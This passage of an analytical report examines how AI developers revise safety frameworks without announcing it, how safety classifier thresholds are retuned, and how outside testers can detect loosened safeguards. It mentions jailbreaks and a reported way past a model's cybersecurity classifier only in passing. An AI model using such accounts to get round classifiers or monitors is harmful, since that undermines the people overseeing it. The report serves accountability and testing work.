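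In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models appear before such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company may be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

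Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined the future requirements so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Readers can at least see that the commitment is gone, whereas they might not have noticed if loose definitions had made it ineffective.

The argument about competitors explains some parts of the rewrite better than others. For the most powerful models, the industry list calls for controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around an internal usage policy. Such controls directly defend against authorized weakening by a leader, and a company can adopt them without its competitors' cooperation, although strict internal controls do slow research, which could matter in a race. In its own list, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have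 AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. This measure is weaker because it can reveal that a chief executive has loosened a safeguard but can't prevent it.

GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. GovAI worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain a promise it doesn't expect to honour.

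### Whether the old promise was binding

Defenders and critics of version 3.0 disagree about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the update by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise its policy. The policy had also stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it couldn't later abandon.

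A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic itself had given the impression that the policy was binding. He wrote that employees had told him so more than a dozen times and had said he should hold the company accountable to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

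The commenter's account concerns private conversations and gives only his side, but the defender's concession makes it more believable. Both sides can be right, since the text allowed the board to change the policy and employees may sincerely have described it as firmer than it was. Anyone who relied on those conversations has reason to feel misled, even though Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure. Nobody outside the company held a veto, so the pause commitment depended on the board's willingness to keep it.

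### OpenAI's clause about competitors and its footnote

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own commitments depend on competitors. It released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on specific risks and "stronger requirements" for reducing them.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. High and Critical are OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Critical is the more severe. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that OpenAI disclosed this change in item 11 of its twelve-item changelog.

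The changelog omits footnote 6, under which models derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A developer can derive a model by distilling an existing one (training another model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further on selected material) or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run).

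The footnote is a sensible default for quantizing, which rarely makes a model more capable. The effects of fine-tuning are less predictable. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all the advanced attack requests in OpenAI's test, while its parent model completed almost none. This difference concerns refusals, and the parent may well have been above the threshold, but it shows how far a derived model can differ from the original. The word "ordinarily" lets OpenAI require more safeguards when a derived model looks dangerous. An outsider who relied on the changelog would not have known to ask when OpenAI requires them.

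Zhu found another change that none of the twelve items covers. The Beta version included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to models so that outsiders could test them. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains in version 2.

### How Zhu counts silent changes

*Silent Revision*, released in September 2026 by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how common such omissions are. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Zhu collected every public version that could still be retrieved. The collection has 43 framework files, nine companion documents, and the changelogs, redlines or announcements in which each company described its revisions.

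Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave Zhu 19 pairs of consecutive versions. For the main analysis, Zhu used twelve of these pairs and either traced each of 710 commitments from the old text to the new or recorded it as an addition. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Changing "we will" to "we may" is therefore material, but renumbering a section is not. A commitment that gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

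Zhu then classifies each change by whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. The change is announced if they would, partially announced if the account names the commitment or its group but leaves out the direction or substance, and silent if the account doesn't identify the commitment even as part of a group.

Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partially announced and S the number silent. The two rates are:

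- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it revised its frontier safety framework from version 2.2 to 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is 67% under a strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 31% under a lenient count, which excludes them.

Zhu's coding is generous. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights in certain security situations, but version 3.0 omits this promise. Anthropic's announcement never mentioned the promise, but Zhu counts its removal as announced because the company explained that it was moving away from hard unilateral commitments in general. The old policy also required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in the effective computing power behind it. Anthropic announced the new schedule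 of reports every three to six months but did not say that it had dropped this trigger, so Zhu counts this change as partially announced.

One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Another concerns security audits, which Anthropic expected in version 2.2 to include independent checks of threat models and tests by renowned outside experts. In a separate compliance document, Anthropic now promises more generally to test its controls regularly and review them independently. Its account of version 3.0 did not connect the two provisions.

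Anthropic's policy requires the company to record in its changelog how each version differs from the previous one. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement. That may satisfy the requirement if the announcement counts as part of the changelog, but the entry itself gives little detail about the 86 changes.

### What the study found

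Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account from the company.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
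| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Together these revisions made 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent by the strict count and 30% by the lenient one. In a typical partial announcement, Google DeepMind said that it had sharpened its definitions. The company had previously set a danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates, but the revision removed the number and the dates and compared progress only with "historical rates".

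xAI made the other four traced revisions and published no account of any of them. They contain 88 material changes. One replaced a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards, and another removed a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a test. The silent rate is undefined without an account, so the 64% excludes xAI. If changes with no account also counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71%.

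About 75% of the traced changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to just under half of all material changes when 173 new commitments, which could not have weakened anything, are included. Meta alone added 57 commitments in 2026. The frameworks are gaining commitments while existing ones mostly get looser, so the counts don't show whether a framework as a whole got weaker.

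The rates also don't reflect how much a change matters. Microsoft's switch from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve counts as one change, and so does the end of Anthropic's duty to pause training. Meta's old framework prohibited releasing a high-risk model, while the new one allows release with enough mitigations. Meta states this plainly in its changelog. Some of the most important loosenings were therefore announced, and the unannounced ones include many minor changes.

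By the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often by that count in seven of the eight revisions with an account. By the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Companies were therefore vaguer about commitments they loosened, but there is little evidence that they were more likely to leave those changes out entirely.

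Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. One is that people writing a changelog describe the changes they set out to make and overlook the individual commitments that changed as a result, which would produce gaps in both directions. The other is that organizations highlight what they add and say less about what they loosen, which fits the 70% and 52% figures better. Neither explanation requires deliberate concealment, and Zhu explicitly draws no conclusion about motive.

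A weakening may also go unnoticed because the company's summary of the changes suggests that none occurred. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced that general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures. The changelog said the update maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu classes the change as silent. A narrower duty to pause training remained until version 3.0. Critics lamented the loss of the pause commitment in February 2026, 16 months after Anthropic had begun to loosen it.

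### Changelogs, redlines and replaced files

Itemised changelogs did not clearly reveal more than narrative announcements. The strict rate was 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones, but with only eight revisions, this gap could be due to chance. Longer accounts didn't help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to 14,274 words but has only three separate items. The evidence that longer lists help is also weak. Zhu finds that revisions with more listed items tended to have lower silent rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58, but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

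A redline shows every textual change, so a revision published with one has a silent rate of zero by definition. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its policy. To see what redlines add, Zhu traced one more revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes: four weakened commitments and one addition. The redline marks all five, but without it, two would have been silent by the strict count and one by the lenient count.

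Anthropic's two summaries of the same revision differ, which is a reason not to rely on only one. On its policy page, Anthropic described two updates and said that neither significantly changed the substance. In the document's changelog, it lists three, including a change to how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, and acknowledges that the new wording of one capability threshold involves "some substantive changes".

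Redlines mark a corrected comma the same way as a deleted safeguard, and they don't show whether a change makes the framework stricter or looser. Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. Redlines are least useful for complete rewrites, as with usage policies, and Anthropic published none for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction.

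Redlines and changelogs also help only when the company acknowledges a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label or web address. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. Meta's replacement, which the Internet Archive helped expose, made two material changes to version 1.1, so copies of that version downloaded a few weeks apart could contain different rules. One change deleted the words "match or" from a description of the models the framework covers, so a model that only equals the most advanced ones is no longer in scope. The other altered the event that triggers Meta's commitment not to release a model.

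Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. The framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Readers can see from the changelog that Anthropic "revised risk tiers" in March 2026, but they can't check whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

### How far to trust the figures

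*Silent Revision* is a preprint by a single author, Zhu. A Claude model first coded the texts, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. Other runs of Claude models repeated the coding to test its reliability, but no other person coded the texts independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled disputes while testing his or her own hypothesis, which leaves room for unconscious bias. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a second human coder would remove that doubt better than another Claude model.

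The coders agreed well on whether a change was material but poorly on whether the company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two further Claude models reached only 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement status, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a vague mention counted as a full or a partial announcement.

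Such disagreements affect only the strict rate, because neither group counts as silent under the lenient rate. On the sample the two models coded, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% using Zhu's codes. The models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the company had pointed to a change at all.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts both groups as silent. The finding that companies don't clearly announce most material changes therefore holds up fairly well, but the share they don't mention at all depends heavily on how one reads a vague mention.

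The figures also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the company clearly announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The study does not compare these rates with other industries, so a silent rate of 64% might be normal for a hospital's or airline's safety manual. Zhu also compared revisions before and after January 2026, when California began to require companies to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before and 67% for the five after, but these are far too few to judge the law's effect.

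### Telling adaptation from weakening

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies publish both their changes and their reasons.

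Anthropic loosened its testing schedule in version 2.0 of its policy, which allowed six months between evaluations instead of the three in the first version. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, which is plausible, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. It also disclosed that its latest evaluations had been three days late. Because Anthropic explained the change, outsiders can ask whether the later tests were more thorough, instead of seeing only that the company missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed.

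Publishing the reason for a revision also gives critics something specific to dispute. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in version 2.2 of its policy so that the standard no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of such a theft, and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from many users tricking the model than from a stolen copy. An expert in insider threats might respond that one thief is enough. Critics can debate the change in this detail because the changelog states it and the reason for it, and a redline shows the exact wording.

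Vague wording lets a company change its decisions without revising its framework, as with a usage policy. Stelling and colleagues point to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in rules about major steps like pausing development. They also found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. If each company may loosen its safeguards when another does, one company's change permits the others to follow, and all of them can still comply with their own frameworks.

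The published text may not match what happens inside a company, as Stelling and colleagues caution. Practice can be stricter than the text, and OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what current law requires. Practice can also fall short of the text. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy mentioned. The new policy dropped the fixed margin because Anthropic considered the science too immature to support one. Someone comparing only the two texts would date that loosening to October 2024, although the company had already been testing without the margin.

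Anthropic has since promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it follows the policy's main procedures. The reviewer checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the board had properly approved an amendment but would not judge whether the amendment was wise. Employees can raise that question if they have the necessary information. Version 3.0 promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July 2026, version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a lightly redacted copy. The changelog lists this change and gives the reason that some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

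## Retuned safety classifiers and tests from outside

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, but a safety classifier's threshold is a number in a company's internal settings. Outsiders learn that it has changed only if the company tells them or if they test the model and notice that different requests get through. In recent announcements about retuned classifiers, Anthropic has given figures for the harmless requests that are no longer blocked, but much less information about harmful ones the classifiers might now miss. Outside testers can detect a large change with a few dozen prompts but may need thousands to detect a small one.

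### What a threshold trades

A classifier tends to give harmful requests high danger scores and harmless ones low scores, but the two groups overlap. A toxicology student's question may well score higher than a poisoner's. Wherever the company sets the threshold for blocking requests, it will block some harmless ones (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (misses). If the classifier stays the same, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

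In an invented example, a company's model receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. Customers complain, so an engineer raises the threshold. The classifier now catches 80% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.3% of the harmless ones. The last row of the table shows what might have happened if the company had trained a better classifier instead.

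| Invented example | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Misses per day | Wrongful blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 95% | 2% | 5 | 20,000 |
| Higher threshold | 80% | 0.3% | 20 | 3,000 |
| Better classifier | 97% | 0.3% | 3 | 3,000 |

The company could truthfully announce "85% fewer false positives", a drop from 20,000 to 3,000, after either raising the threshold or training the better classifier. Raising the threshold quadruples the number of misses, while training the better classifier reduces it by two fifths. A customer couldn't tell from the announcement which change the company had made.

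The company's own staff might not notice either if they look only at blocked requests. About one blocked request in 210 is harmful under the old threshold, and about one in 39 under the higher one. The filter would look much more accurate to someone reviewing a sample of blocked requests, because the 15 extra harmful requests it misses never appear in the sample. To find them, the company has to test the classifier on requests it already knows are harmful.

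Whether the higher threshold is a mistake depends on what the classifier is meant to block. Wrongly blocking 17,000 fewer people a day probably justifies missing 15 more harmful requests if those requests are for insults or pirated films, but probably not if they are for help with a biological weapon.

### How Anthropic described its own changes

Anthropic retuned the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 several times in the summer of 2026. The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a precaution. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and has said openly that it can adjust the margin's size. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, explained that the company had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which meant the classifiers would block more harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones.

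The same post announced a tighter classifier, which Anthropic trained after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover harmful requests in general. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. At launch, the system had sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology homework, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

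Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of only moving a threshold. It first rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and produced new training data. After retraining, it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, meaning content with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The word "generally" is the post's only information about how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so it may catch more of them than before or somewhat fewer.

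Anthropic's June post implies that a smaller margin means more misses unless the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it has, which is plausible because a classifier that blocks nearly everything about biology leaves a lot of room for improvement. Most of the questions it now lets through are probably as innocent as the examples. The percentage of harmful requests caught before and after the update would show whether misses increased. Anthropic has reason to be careful with such figures, because a detailed breakdown by topic could direct attackers to the weakest area, but a single pair of percentages from a private test set would reveal much less.

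Anthropic later described the same 85% differently. The August post gave it as the fall in all biology-related diversions. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next model in September, gave it as the fall in diversions of harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If nearly all diverted requests were harmless, the two figures would be almost equal, as they are in the invented example. But only the September version is a claim about false positives, which requires the company to decide which requests count as harmless.

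That decision can change too. Anthropic also announced that its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 "block 60% fewer false positives than before", partly, it explained, because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Before September, the classifier was meant to block such requests. Some of the improvement therefore came from a change in what Anthropic permits and some from a more precise classifier, and the 60% figure doesn't separate the two. Anthropic did state the change next to the figure; otherwise, readers would have mistaken a new permission for a technical improvement.

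Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards from two outside organizations and reported that nobody had found a jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) of critical severity. It also said that it had chosen a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities, and that the safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. This evidence is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't include the share of ordinary harmful requests that get through, which is what a higher threshold changes.

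### When both figures improve

A company can reduce false positives and misses together, and Anthropic has some evidence that it has done so. Its first "constitutional classifiers", trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the jailbreak success rate in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%, which Anthropic described at the time as not statistically significant.

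Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which makes the decision. The probe can be oversensitive because its flag alone doesn't block a request. The stronger classifier evaluates the question and answer together, rather than separately as the old system did. In a month of real traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original. In 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability.

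These two results come much closer to a full account than a fall in false positives alone. They don't give a miss rate like the 5% in the invented example, because the 198,000 attempts came from people probing for weaknesses and weren't a sample of harmful requests. The measure of robustness also changed between the two generations, from the success rate in an automated test to the number of vulnerabilities found. The conference paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a third measure and reports that no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Each measure is reasonable, but readers can't work out from them how many more harmful requests the new system catches.

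Anthropic reported that its classifier for nuclear weapons queries detected 94.8% of harmful queries and produced no false positives in what it called preliminary testing on synthetic data. It also reported that 96.2% of the labels were correct overall, which implies that about three quarters of the test exchanges were harmful. Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so a false positive rate too low to show up in this test could still produce many wrongful blocks a day. Even so, anyone who retunes the classifier later can compare its detection and false positive rates with the published ones.

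### What repeated testing can detect

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on announcements can send the same set of prompts to a model at regular intervals and count how many it blocks. The number of prompts needed depends on how small a change the tester wants to find. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power). If p₁ is the old block rate, p₂ the new one and p̄ their average, the standard formula for the number of prompts in each round is:

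n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

| Block rate on harmful prompts falls from 95% to | Prompts needed per round |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 75 |
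| 87% | About 200 |
| 90% | About 435 |
| 93% | About 2,200 |

A student could therefore detect the threshold change in the invented example, from 95% to 80%, in an afternoon, but detecting a fall to 93% would take an organization with a budget.

A company can arrive at a large change through small ones. Suppose it lets the block rate fall by two percentage points a quarter, from 95% to 87% over a year, and an outside tester sends 200 prompts each quarter. The tester has only about a 10% chance of noticing any particular quarterly drop by comparing each round with the one before, but an 80% chance of noticing the full year's drop by comparing the last round with the first. Outside testers should therefore compare every round with a fixed baseline, because comparing only with the previous quarter makes each lower rate the standard for the next.

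Using identical prompts in every round can reduce the number of prompts needed. The formula treats the rounds as two separate samples, but a tester with a fixed set can also see which individual prompts changed from blocked to allowed. If six prompts change, the probability that all six would go the same way by chance is about 3%. In the best case, where every change is in one direction, around 400 prompts would be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 93%. In practice, the same prompt may be blocked one day and allowed the next, so a tester has to repeat each round to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

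The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. A request that scores far above the threshold stays blocked when the threshold rises modestly, so a set of extreme examples could show no change. Borderline prompts are more informative, and many are harmless, so a tester can use them to detect that the boundary has moved without asking for anything dangerous. But the tester can't tell from harmless prompts why it moved. When a classifier stops blocking questions about blood tests, the company may have raised the threshold or trained a better classifier, and only harmful prompts can distinguish the two. Sending hundreds of those may get the tester's account suspended.

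The website seconds0 published a small test of this kind for Fable 5, with 120 fixed questions, the outcome of each, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. Some are standard exam questions in college medicine and chemistry, such as how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. The author warned that wrongful blocks made Fable 5 risky for automated work involving the life sciences, because a single block could halt a session. Because the questions and outcomes are public, anyone could have rerun the test after 7 August to check Anthropic's claim about false positives, though harmless questions can't measure how often the classifiers miss harmful requests.

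Testers can count blocks only if they can see them. Fable 5 came out in June with hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and apologized. The company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because they can be probed, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also warned users to expect more false positives as it refined the visible version (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since attackers can probe a visible filter as easily as researchers can. But a tester counting blocks would have found none from the hidden safeguards, however strict or loose they were.

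The results also apply only to the account that ran the test, so they can't reveal another customer's exemption.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

Companies could make outside tests much more useful by stating exactly which system is being tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines how far they do so. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience "without corresponding public disclosure". An undisclosed change to a classifier qualifies even if the model's weights stay the same. Silent updates differ from Zhu's silent changes, which are gaps in a company's account of a revised document.

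Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used 29 questions in seven groups, about topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether one can trace a safety evaluation to the model it describes. They used four separate questions to score seven hosts that serve other companies' models, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

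The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta had the fewest points, with 8, and OpenAI the most, with 23. The total is less informative than the pattern behind it:

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Have a public changelog | 8 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Name the exact version they evaluated | 1, in part |
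| Let outsiders match the served system to a published evaluation | 0 |
| Tie their usage policy to a model version | 0 |

The companies test their models and publish a good deal about it, but customers can't establish whether the results describe the system that answers today. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which of these produced the scores.

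Anthropic earned its partial point because it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7 and gives its recent models fixed names. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities came from other internal versions, including ones without safeguards. The model name in a response is only the company's claim about which model produced it, and it doesn't identify the classifier or system prompt running alongside the model. Verifying that claim would require cryptographic proof of what the company serves.

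The problem gets worse when several companies serve the same model. Azure adds default content filters that OpenAI's own service lacks, so Azure may block a request that the same GPT-5 model would answer on OpenAI's service. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a developer service disclosed the exact model version its chatbot was using. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore can't assume the results hold for a business that connects its software to the model.

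A low score means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence of a practice, but a company may still keep excellent records internally. One of them did the scoring, and the other checked the evidence for each score but did not score independently. Relying on one scorer matters most where the questions require interpretation. For example, the paper's count of companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing models is four in one place and three in another. The zeros are more reliable because the authors searched specifically for counterexamples before accepting them.

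### Terms that discourage testing

According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere, which scored well on openness, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have clauses against building competing products, which they could stretch to cover a test they dislike.

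The count of six depends on that reading. A university that publishes block rates isn't building a rival chatbot, and most lawyers would probably agree. The paper's example of enforcement is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. News reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons, but OpenAI is a direct competitor, not a typical tester. Still, a researcher without a legal department may decide not to run a test that a company might consider a violation of a vague clause, particularly if the test involves dangerous prompts.

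Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set time. Testers should notify the company only after they have collected the results, because if it knows in advance which account will run a test and when, it could treat that account differently.

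Governments can get around these obstacles by agreement with the developer. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's classifiers before and after the June update, and Anthropic reported that the center found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has also promised to share with the government the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks or misuse. Testers with this kind of access could use harmful prompts and directly measure how many the classifiers miss. So far the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of the center's findings.

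### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Developers who want stability usually request a "pinned" version of a model, whose fixed name is supposed to keep referring to the same version. A convenience name can switch to a different version without warning. For example, deepseek-chat referred to ten documented releases over 19 months. An earlier study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how each model handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions.

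In *Auditing a Moving Target*, published in November 2026, Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, tested whether a pinned name is more reliable. Facchini asked models to act as investors, read a pitch for a start-up, and decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so Facchini could measure nine forms of bias, such as a preference for graduates of Harvard or Oxford.

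One of the models was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini sent it 5,400 requests in September 2025 and again in September 2026, using the same prompts. The extra money for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000 on average. In a joint test of all nine biases, the two years differed by an amount that chance would produce only about once in 200 times. Facchini repeated the test in October 2026 and found no detectable change from September, which suggests that the difference over the year was more than ordinary variation.

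The evidence is good but not conclusive. None of the nine biases changed significantly on its own under the strictest test. Even with 5,400 requests a round, the fall in the elite premium was about the smallest change the study could reliably detect. Facchini's software also didn't record which model OpenAI reported serving in 2025, so the model's identity is inferred from the program's code. If the model's behaviour did change, OpenAI may have altered the equipment and settings around it or replaced the model itself, and it isn't possible to tell which from the answers.

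Facchini's method for testing investment advice can also be used to test safety filters. Facchini saved the exact prompts, kept a baseline and repeated the test after five weeks to measure how much the answers varied in the short term. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew significantly in those five weeks, although Facchini had requested the same model with the same settings. Someone with only two rounds of tests, a year apart, might have attributed such a shift to gradual change.

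Other researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect that a company has swapped or altered a model, such as tracking the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. These methods could work well for changes to the model, but they would probably miss a raised threshold, because a separate classifier can become more lenient without affecting the model's probabilities. To detect a raised threshold, testers have to send prompts that the classifier might block.

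Facchini also read what five model developers and one host promise about stability. Four of the six offer pinned model names, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model behind the name will stay the same. That promise excludes safety filters, infrastructure, routing and default settings. For instance, when Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, it had a new safety filter but unchanged weights. Anthropic announced that change, but it could also loosen a filter without breaking its promise about the model.

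Testers also lose their baselines when companies retire models. They can compare a replacement with the old results but can no longer repeat the old test to check those results. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy for such models is six. Mistral also gave three months instead of six for one of its models.

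### Which changes a company should disclose

Companies can't reasonably announce every corrected comma in a system prompt, and rules that require them to report "material" changes leave them to decide what is material. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
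| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
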